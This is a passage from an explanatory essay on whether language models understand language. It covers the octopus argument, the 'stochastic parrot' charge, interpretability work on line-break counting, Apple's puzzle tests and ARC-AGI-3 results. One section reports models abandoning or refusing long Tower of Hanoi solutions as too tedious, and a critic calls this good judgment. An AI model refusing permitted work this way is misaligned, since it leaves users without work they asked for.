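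The paper's answer is that people learn concepts along with words, and that members of one community can be assumed to have the same concepts. This assumption is reasonable because people with similar bodies in the same surroundings will very probably form similar concepts, but it relies on probability. If improbable interpretations don't prevent two people from understanding each other, the mere possibility of the ants doesn't prevent a model from understanding us.

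Guerzhoy suggests that a learner could choose between interpretations as scientists choose between theories that fit the same data, by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Astronomers once had only lights in the sky as evidence, and many theories fit such data. For centuries they made their predictions fit by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the main orbits, and even Copernicus used them. Kepler worked out his theory largely from Tycho Brahe's observations. The octopus could also look for the simplest interpretation, perhaps beginning with messages that follow the tides, which it can feel for itself. Guerzhoy admits that this is a kind of cheating, and suggests that constants such as π could serve instead, since π has the same value underwater.

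Astronomers are an imperfect parallel for the octopus because they already had eyes and a language. Their case shows that a learner can discover what lies behind limited data, but not that it can do so with no grounding. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus couldn't succeed. In his paper on the Ingenia theorem, he adds that whether such learning works depends on what our universe is like. If so, it is hard to show in advance, as Bender and Koller hoped to, that such learning must fail.

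Choosing the simplest interpretation does not remove every ambiguity. If the islanders meant "right" by "left" and "left" by "right", and lived in a mirror image of their world, their messages would be the same, apart from reports of a few rare effects in particle physics. Neither interpretation is simpler, so the octopus could never learn which side "left" is. But seeing one hand labelled "left" would be enough for it to interpret the word in every sentence.

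### Models that see and act

Many current models receive more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* sometimes uses "language model" for systems that also process images, and it devotes a chapter to models that connect vision and language to action. Searle thought that putting his room inside a robot would change nothing, since a camera would only supply more symbols. Bender and Koller disagree, saying that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of successful communication. Their argument therefore does not apply to a model trained on captioned pictures or sound recordings with descriptions.

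The argument also no longer fits many models that write programs. Bender and Koller identify the meaning of a Java program with its pairs of inputs and outputs, and say that a model trained on code alone would lack them. Today's models can run a program, read the result and revise the code, and developers can use the results in training, which gives a model those pairs.

Pictures have so far improved models' answers to questions about the senses less than one might expect. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested 30 models, some of them on 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell. One question asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. In four cases they could compare a model trained on images with a similar text-only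 model:

| Text-only model | Score | With images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | 41.64% | 3.39 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | 45.64% | 2.68 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | 51.00% | 1.64 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | 63.89% | 1.57 points |

The average gain was 2.32 points. The larger text-only Qwen2 model, which had also been trained to follow instructions, scored about 13 points higher than the smaller one. The best model scored 69%, compared with 86% for people, and nearly all the models did worst on questions about sight.

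Training on images did not help most with the visual questions, as it should have if missing grounding were the main reason for the low scores. A sceptic could still take the scores as a sign that the models lack something that bodies give people. Perhaps still pictures are the wrong kind of grounding for questions about elbows, and a model would need to move a body. The models are also old by now, and the test leaves out the most obvious benefit of training on images because its questions contain no pictures. A model trained on images can learn to pick out a coconut in a photograph, which the octopus could never do.

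The charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" is about their training task: they learn only to predict sequences. Adding images and actions to the training data does not answer this charge, because a model can still learn to predict the next word, whether in a caption or a telegram.

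## The claim that language models only predict the next word

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the parrot comparison in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mainly about the problems with ever larger language models, such as the energy they use and the prejudices they pick up from the internet. They also warned that people would mistake fluent output for understanding. They described a language model as stitching together pieces of language from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but no information about what they mean. They called it a parrot for this reason, and "stochastic" because chance plays a part in its output. They use "understanding" to mean a grasp of meaning, as Bender and Koller do in their octopus thought experiment.

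### Why fluency proves so little

The argument is partly about readers. When people read a text, they form an idea of who wrote it and what that person believes and wants to get across. Bender and colleagues say that we do this with any text in a language we know, even if there was no writer. In one of their examples, GPT-3 continued a short prompt about a Russian mercenary group with questions and answers, including a detailed career history of the group's leader. The result reads like the work of someone who knows the subject, but Bender and colleagues hold that this coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

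The strongest version of the argument runs:

1. Training rewards a language model only for giving a high probability to the word that comes next.
2. A system could learn to do this, and so to write fluently, without understanding anything.
3. So a model's fluency is no reason to think that it understands.

This version of the argument doesn't depend on models writing badly. Models are trained to write fluently, so we should expect a well-trained one to do so whether or not it understands. As evidence of understanding, fluency therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

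Bender and colleagues say that language models don't understand language at all. They support this with Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, and with failures like BERT's on the test without cue words. Many people now argue more briefly that a language model *only* predicts the next word and so can't understand. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) makes the fair point about this change that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad criticism of the technology and its harms, and became a general theory of what the models are.

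### The training goal in numbers

During the first stage of training, known as pretraining, a model receives a penalty, or *loss*, for each word of a text. The loss depends on the probability *p* that the model gave to the word before seeing it. For a text of N words, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and each probability takes account of all the earlier words. A word that the model considered certain costs nothing, and an unlikely word costs a lot. Real models do this with tokens, but whole words make the example simpler. Suppose the text is "Tigers often pounce" and the model gives these invented probabilities:

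| Word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| often | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| pounce | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Average | | 3.07 |

Training then changes the model's numerical settings slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If many such changes raise the probability of "pounce" to 0.40, the loss for that word falls to 0.92 and the average loss to 2.84.

The formula for the loss contains only the probabilities. If a model gives "pounce" a probability of 0.40 after "Tigers often", the loss is the same whether it does so because the word often followed that phrase in its training text or because it has some internal record of how tigers hunt.

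### Three meanings of "only predicts"

"It only predicts the next word" can be a statement about the *training goal*. As a description of pretraining, it is accurate.

The claim can also be about the form of the output. A language model outputs a probability for each token that could come next, and Lin accepts that this is true of current models. But we learn little from this about where the probabilities come from, just as we can't tell whether a chess player has planned ten moves ahead from the fact that she makes one move at a time.

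Finally, the claim can be about the *learned computation*, which is what happens inside the model between the text and the probabilities. In this sense, saying that a model only predicts means that it has learned nothing except which words tend to go together. This is a much stronger claim than the other two, and they don't establish it. For example, a model could learn to complete "417 + 268 =" by storing every sum in its training data or by learning to add. Both methods work on sums it has seen, but only the second works on new ones, so training on varied enough text can favor learning to add.

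The argument that language models only predict the next word, and therefore don't understand, is based on their training goal and the form of their output. But its conclusion depends on what computation the models learned, which this evidence doesn't establish. Critics show this gap by applying the same reasoning to people.

### People as predictors

Scott Alexander recommended the proves-too-much objection in a 2013 essay and used it in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that the sceptics confuse several levels of describing a mind. The table is based on his comparison.

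| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| How it learns | By predicting what the senses will report next | By predicting the next token |
| What it learns | Facts about tigers, methods of arithmetic | Probably also a model of the world |
| How it stores this | Strange patterns in groups of neurons | Strange patterns in lists of numbers |

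Evolution favoured people who had children, but someone doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about sex or how good marks might lead to a good job and a family. If a system could do only what the process that shaped it rewarded, people couldn't do arithmetic. Alexander also mentions the monk who takes a vow of celibacy, even though evolution optimised his brain for reproduction.

Alexander admits that this comparison is "slightly off", because evolution corresponds to the companies, not to token prediction. He draws a closer parallel with *predictive coding*, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and compares the prediction with what arrives. He says the brain learns by adjusting its connections to reduce the error. In his deliberately simplified example, a child learns addition partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say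 after "three plus three is". By "understanding" he means ordinary thought that draws on a model of the world.

Two other versions of the charge assume less about the brain. Keller and Eisenmann use only the comparison with evolution. They call it a misconception that a simple training goal implies simple processing, since the goals of survival and reproduction led to complicated aims such as defending territory and forming social bonds. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say that the parrot argument "overgeneralizes", because human thinking also involves much pattern recognition and statistical learning.

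Goldstein and Levinstein's version is the easiest to resist. A sceptic can agree that people recognise patterns but reply that people also do other things, which models don't. Keller and Eisenmann's is the hardest to resist because it directly challenges the inference from a simple goal to simple processing, and nobody doubts that evolution produced creatures that can add. It shows that a simple goal can lead to complicated thought, but finding out whether this has happened in a language model requires studying the model.

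Goldstein and Levinstein also draw on the view, held by some philosophers, that an internal state represents something if a process such as natural selection favoured the state for keeping track of that thing. Toads, for instance, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and those states helped their ancestors catch flies. Training could work in a similar way. If keeping track of physical facts helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook, training will favour states that track those facts. The goal of predicting the next word would then be a reason to expect the model to represent the world, although only examining the model can confirm that it does.

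### How a model decides to end a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports such an examination, done at Anthropic on the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It studies how the model predicts line breaks, a task that is next-token prediction in the most literal sense. Many court rulings, old emails and computer programs have lines of limited width, and a line break is a token like any other, so a model that learns from such texts has to predict where the lines will end.

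A person can see that the edge of the page is near, but Haiku receives only a series of numbers that stand for tokens of varying length. In one example, lines held up to 50 characters and the current line already had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, which would have made 52, so the line had to end before it. Gurnee and colleagues also rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the line breaks correctly at every width.

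They then looked for the steps inside the model:

1. The model estimates how many characters the current line contains. Ten internal features share this work, each responding most strongly to a certain range, such as 35 to 55 characters. Together their values trace a curve that twists through six dimensions, and the position on the curve gives the count, much as the position of a clock's hand gives the time.
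2. The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve.
3. Certain parts of the model rotate one curve against the other, so that the two match when the line is almost full. Several parts do this with slightly different offsets, which together give a more exact estimate of the space left.
4. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word is too long.

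Finding a count inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the internal count in the "aluminum" example with values typical of other counts, without changing the text. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. When they erased the six dimensions, predictions got much worse only where a line break came next.

In this task, at least, the model has learned to count, compare and then predict, rather than to rely on which words tend to go together. Keller and Eisenmann report other cases from the same line of research. When Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first gets from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Models that write rhyming poems pick possible rhymes before they begin the line, so they consider more than the next word.

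Goldstein and Levinstein rely on an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the contents of each square from the model's internal values with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, which would be hard to explain if it had memorised games.

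These results come from narrow tasks. Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, and other models may work differently. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks, and HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), a partial replication with freely available models, disagrees with some of Anthropic's findings. But one clear case refutes the claim that a system trained on prediction can learn only associations between words.

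### How good the parallel with people is

Alexander's closer parallel depends on predictive coding, which he supports with a quotation from Wikipedia. Brains certainly make predictions, which is why people are startled when they step down for a stair that isn't there. The claim that brains learn mainly by predicting the next sensation is much less certain. Neurons often respond less to something expected, as the theory implies. But they also respond less to something repeated, because they adapt to it, and experimenters have trouble separating the two effects.

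Critics also point out that if brains only tried to avoid surprises, people should be happiest in a dark, silent room. Defenders answer that a body has built-in expectations, such as being fed, that the dark room would soon fail to meet. This answer may work, but it relies on needs and goals that a model doesn't get from predicting text.

If predictive coding turns out to be wrong, Alexander loses his claim that people are predictors in nearly the same sense as language models. His point that we can learn little about what a person is thinking from what evolution selects for would still hold, and it is enough to defeat the short argument.

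Another difference is that people act on what they predict. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. A child can learn this by pushing the needle, while someone who has only old weather records sees low readings and storms together and can't intervene. Keller and Eisenmann mention the worry that training on correlations alone may not give a model knowledge of causes, which Mitchell and Krakauer consider part of humanlike understanding.

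This is a relevant difference between the model and the brain, and it applies best to a model fresh from pretraining. Such a model can read reports by people who did push the needle, but it has never tested anything itself. Current systems can test things, because a model's output may be a command to run a program or search a database. In one of Lin's examples, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Much of that success came from the databases, so the score is weak evidence of what the model itself understands. But the example does show that a system can act on the world by predicting one token at a time.

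Training now also includes reinforcement learning after pretraining, which adjusts a model according to how well people or automatic checks rate its answers. Lin stresses that this changes the same settings that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top. A model that has only been through pretraining may respond to a question with more questions, as GPT-3 did with the mercenaries, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable, even where a typical web page would have continued differently, so the model's probabilities are no longer forecasts of existing text.

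Line 1 of the strongest argument is therefore out of date for most models people use. A sceptic could replace it with "training rewards a model only for predicting text and for giving answers that score well". The new line is accurate, but it leaves the same gap between the training goal and the learned computation. It also describes models as a little more like people, who learn from the consequences of what they do.

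### Errors that come from prediction

A sceptic would do better to drop the word "only" and ask how the training affects the model's behaviour. A model rewarded in training for producing probable text may favour such text even in tasks where probability is irrelevant, and this claim can be tested.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Decoding means moving every letter back, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an unlikely string of words, and a short program gets both right every time. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

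Later tests found the same pattern, though with higher accuracy. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy had GPT-4 decode messages step by step. Its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how probable the answer was. McCoy and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to receive extensive reinforcement learning in reasoning, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable.

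The gap in scores between probable and improbable messages was 38 percentage points for GPT-4 in 2023 and 45 for o1, although the tests were not identical. Reinforcement learning had raised the scores without removing the influence of probability. These are old models, and a current one that can run programs could avoid the problem by writing a decoder. The results are still good evidence about what the tested models had learned to compute. GPT-4 was not simply moving letters back, or the meaning of the message would have made no difference. It also wasn't just writing a likely sentence, since then it would hardly ever have decoded an improbable one.

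So there is no single answer to whether a model "only predicts". Haiku has a counting procedure for line breaks, while GPT-4's method for ciphers seems to have mixed a procedure with guesses about what people usually write. This agrees with Queloz and Beckmann's view that a language model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality. It is also consistent with Alexander, who expects training to leave a model with its own strengths and weaknesses.

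The repaired argument concerns reliable competence, and it gives users a practical reason to be careful when the correct answer is unusual. It doesn't show that models lack understanding in the other two senses. People make similar mistakes when they proofread, because they tend to see the word they expect, but those mistakes don't show that they can't read.

### A word processor also counts

One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that it was odd to ban AI-sounding comments on an essay arguing that models are about as intelligent as people. Another replied that the essay instead argues that "it's just a next-token predictor" doesn't help in deciding whether a model is intelligent.

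The others are cautious too. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Keller and Eisenmann say only that it is too early to dismiss the possibility that models understand. Lin says current models have a good deal of "functional understanding", the ability to use information appropriately in different tasks, but denies that they understand as humans do.

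Their caution is justified, because the evidence against "only" would prove too much if someone used it as evidence for understanding. A word processor also counts the characters in a line, compares the count with the width of the page and starts a new line if the next word won't fit. It does this more accurately than Haiku but doesn't understand the text, so counting and comparing aren't enough for understanding.

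But programmers wrote the word processor's rule, while Haiku's developed during training. This makes Haiku's procedure more interesting as evidence of what training can produce, since a process that leads to counting may also lead to more impressive abilities. To find out whether it has, researchers need tasks that a system without understanding would probably fail. Sceptics say they have found such tasks in puzzles that become too hard for the models as the number of steps grows.

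## Failures on puzzles that people also fail

The best-known tests of this kind are in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple studied reasoning models. These are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working, or "thinking", before they answer. The researchers concluded that these models lack a general ability to solve problems. Critics replied that by the same standard people lack it too. The dispute is about reliable competence, particularly whether a system that solves a short puzzle has a method that still works on a longer one.

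### Apple's four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time until the whole stack is on the third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must change places by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

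The experimenters could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 for n disks | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 for n checkers of each colour | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs, for most models |
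| Blocks World | grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks | by 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

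On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, and every model failed on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they started to write less, although they were far from their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on what extra thinking can achieve.

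Two other results seemed to support the same conclusion. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12, which is odd for a solver that follows one method throughout.

### Small errors over many moves

The argument from these failures can be put in three lines:

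1. A system with a general method for a puzzle does not break down when the puzzle gets longer.
2. Reasoning models break down on the Tower of Hanoi at about 8 disks.
3. So they have no general method for it.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, applied this reasoning to himself. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, he says he almost certainly couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake and would write a short program instead. He concludes, "By the paper's logic, I lack 'generalizable reasoning.'"

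Simple arithmetic supports his claim. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it completes a puzzle of *m* moves with probability *p<sup>m</sup>*.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

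Someone who gets 99% of the moves right probably knows how the puzzle works, but would finish the 10-disk version without an error about once in 29,000 attempts. So line 1 is false if "break down" means failing to write out a perfect solution.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, complain that Shojaee and colleagues never compared their results with a curve of this kind. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) does apply a model of accumulating errors to the same four puzzles. It argues that what such systems can learn depends on the solution's length, the number of possible moves and how local each move's effects are.

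However, the curve fits Apple's results badly. The solution for 8 disks is about twice as long as the one for 7, so a solver with a constant error rate should solve an 8-disk puzzle about as often as it would solve two 7-disk puzzles in a row. If Claude had solved 75% of the 7-disk puzzles, it should have solved about 56% of the 8-disk ones, but it solved almost none. River Crossing fits even worse. A solver that gets 99% of its moves right would complete the 11-move puzzle with three pairs about 90% of the time, but Claude typically went wrong around the fourth move.

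Shojaee and colleagues also made R1 choose its most probable token every time, to see whether chance was causing the errors. It still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so with one fewer disk. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because a solver with no randomness can still get one move in a hundred wrong.

### Should a machine have human limits?

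The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, welcomed Apple's results. But he grants in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that the argument has a weakness, since many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks. He answers that people invented computers to do long and tedious calculations reliably. Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with an AI program in 1957, and first-year students now write programs that solve it without error. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus adds that cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make mistakes in arithmetic, so we have every right to expect more of a machine.

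This is a good reason not to trust a language model with a long procedure when an ordinary program would do. That people fail too is no objection, because nobody should use people as calculators either. But this conclusion is different from the one in line 3. A few lines of code can solve the puzzle at any size without understanding it, and a person who fully understands it can still lose track at move 300. Comparing the model with a calculator therefore doesn't show whether it has a general method.

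Marcus also argues that the failures differ, because people often fail when they run out of memory, whereas a language model has gigabytes of it. But most of that memory holds what the model learned in training. To solve the puzzle, the model has to use the text it has written so far to work out where every disk is after each move, much as a person would use notes made with pencil and paper.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the leaders of the Apple study, gave Marcus a better answer. He said that the models' written thoughts did not look logical, and that the models failed even when they had the algorithm and only needed to follow it. He was not arguing that people have no limits. If people would do much better with the algorithm, this is a real difference between them and the models.

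The algorithms that Shojaee and colleagues supplied make this evidence weaker than it sounds. The one for the Tower of Hanoi moves a stack by first moving everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, then moving the largest disk, then moving the rest on top of it. The models had probably seen this textbook example many times in training, so the prompt gave them little new information. Shojaee and colleagues answered that objection by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they gave for it is only a search procedure that tries every possible move and backs up whenever it gets stuck. Following it by hand may take far more steps than the solution itself, and a person would gain little from it either.

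### Refusals, output limits and impossible crossings

Other critics argued that the tests had not measured reasoning. The reply that spread most widely was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. 9to5Mac (2025) presented the reply as a "detailed rebuttal", but The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire", though some of its points are correct.

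One objection is about the length of the answers. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a model with room for 64,000 tokens could write out the solution for at most 12 or perhaps 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the larger puzzles from their study. But the solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the models usually made their first mistake within the first 50 moves. Lawsen admits in a corrected version that the collapse came well before the limit. Khan and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a ceiling at about 13 disks matches the reported failures.

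The objection about River Crossing is correct. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original study counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another re-examination of the puzzles, also criticises the study for this. The revised Apple paper drops these cases, though it says only that the puzzle changes character at six pairs, where a boat that holds four is best. This leaves the models' failures on the three-pair puzzle, which has a short solution.

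When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test, he found a simple explanation for the fall in effort. From 9 disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through the algorithm. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, often refused to try, calling the 10-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone". Chan regards this as good judgment. Goedecke, who tried some of Apple's prompts on R1, also considers whether models give up beyond a certain puzzle size, but doubts that such a threshold is fixed.

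The models wrote less on the largest puzzles because they gave up, which is poor evidence that they can't reason. But Chan saw them give up only on puzzles with 9 or more disks, so this doesn't explain why Claude failed with 8.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Nearly all the answers were right, though he ran only a few trials. Chan treats the models' ability to write such programs and explain the method as evidence that they understand the puzzle. Marcus replies that a model can retrieve well-known code without understanding how it works. His objection is fair for a puzzle as famous as the Tower of Hanoi.

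### What a fair comparison requires

Marcus says that many people fail with 8 disks, and Chan predicts that he would fail with 10, but neither they nor Shojaee and colleagues give a measured human score. Marcus also says that a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn the game. But a child with a wooden toy can see where the disks are, and doesn't have to write out a list of moves that a program will reject for a single mistake.

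A fair test would give people the same instructions, practice, answer format and tools as the models. Shojaee and colleagues have a sensible reason for not allowing programs. A teacher who sets a calculus exam wants to know whether the student understands calculus, not whether the student can use software. Under that rule, the people would have to work by hand too.

Shojaee and colleagues also cite the Chinese room to show that a system can use tools well without understanding the problem. The same example counts against their own test. The man in Searle's room follows an algorithm perfectly without understanding any of the Chinese, so a perfect list of moves wouldn't show that a model understood the puzzle.

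In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do, and *performance* is what it actually does in particular circumstances. A pianist with a broken finger may play a piece badly but still know it. Firestone recommended testing people under the machine's constraints, or the machine under people's, before concluding that a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence.

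The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Line 1 of the argument from Apple's puzzles does this, because it sets a standard that people don't meet. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two other mistakes. One is overlooking an obstacle that hides a model's competence, and a rule against writing programs could be such an obstacle. The other is dismissing a model's method because people would not use it.

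The distinction can also become an excuse, since a defender can blame any failure on the circumstances. Researchers can prevent this by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the failure goes away.

In 2022, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, re-examined a comparison of people and language models on sentences that have one clause inside another, such as "The dogs that the man near the trees feeds bark." The reader has to match "feeds" with "man" and "bark" with "dogs". Earlier research had found that people handled the hardest of these sentences more reliably than the models did, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt containing much less than the people's training, they did better than the people had, even on sentences with more levels of nesting than the people had faced. He also reanalyzed the human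 data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

When conditions were closer to equal, the models no longer appeared to lack competence. Khan and colleagues did part of the same work for River Crossing, although they tested no people. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some attempts it answered that the puzzle was "logically impossible", though it has a solution. When it could run programs, it solved that puzzle and one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but it tested the plan, found the fault and chose another method. An older model, GPT-4o, could also run programs and solved the puzzle with five pairs, but with 20 it followed a faulty plan to the end.

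o4-mini is less likely to have succeeded by retrieving famous code, because it had to detect that its first plan had failed. It could find and check a method with a computer's help, but the result without tools suggests that it could not carry out a long search in its written reasoning alone.

### A test that people pass

Pointing to human mistakes doesn't defend a model that fails on puzzles people can solve. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easy and machines find hard, released ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small environments like video games, with no instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by experiment. People solved every environment. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The score reflects efficiency as well as success, but the difference was still very large.

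The foundation had measured how people did on the tests, so nobody could answer that people fail them too. The low score was therefore good evidence that the models of March 2026 lacked a competence that people have, but much weaker evidence that later models would lack it. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, and in September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

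On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context as it plays. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. Comparing the model with people requires deciding whether those features are outside help or serve the same purpose as a person's ordinary memory. Either way, the lower score understates what the model could do with better support.

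Developers may have trained their models for games of this type. Marcus similarly argues that larger models sometimes improve on puzzles because of training aimed at the problem, and that outsiders can't tell when this has happened. If developers did train for these games, the September scores are weaker evidence of how a model would do in an unfamiliar situation, but they still show that the failure in March did not mark a fixed limit.

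Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Chan points out that people have made similar claims about neural networks for about 60 years. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer could not compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, though networks with more layers can. Chan therefore asks anyone who claims to have found a fundamental limit to explain why researchers won't overcome it. A fair comparison with people can show that a model lacks an ability now, but not why that limit would last.

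## Judging machines by the evidence we accept for people

However well a machine does on a test, someone can object that it isn't really thinking. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that this standard would also prevent us from concluding that other people think.

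### The polite convention

On the most extreme version of Jefferson's view, Turing said, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine. Applied to people, the reasoning runs:

1. Nobody can tell from behaviour alone that something thinks.
2. With other people, behaviour is all that anyone has to go on.
3. So nobody can tell that other people think.

Turing remarked that instead of arguing about this, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to give up the argument rather than accept line 3. He proposed a test, the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge can ask follow-up questions, so Turing imagined a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" having to say why "a spring day" wouldn't do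 as well. It answers that this wouldn't scan, and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he also granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that we must solve the mystery before answering his question about machines.

Line 2 is open to doubt. We also know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and each of us knows that one such brain, our own, thinks. Turing's reply defeats anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that the same conversation is equally good evidence when it comes from a machine.

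Searle faced a similar objection to his Chinese room argument, which he called the other minds reply. According to this reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer passes the same tests, we must credit it with understanding too. Searle answered that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He thought that what he attributes couldn't be just running a program and giving the right output, because the room does both without understanding.

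It is fair to distinguish understanding from the evidence for it, as we distinguish a fever from a thermometer reading. Someone who treats conversation as evidence of understanding can accept the distinction and still ask how good the evidence is. Searle also treated behaviour as evidence. He credited apes and dogs with mental states because he couldn't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. He said he would also credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with mental states, but would stop if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

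### The case made in *Nature*

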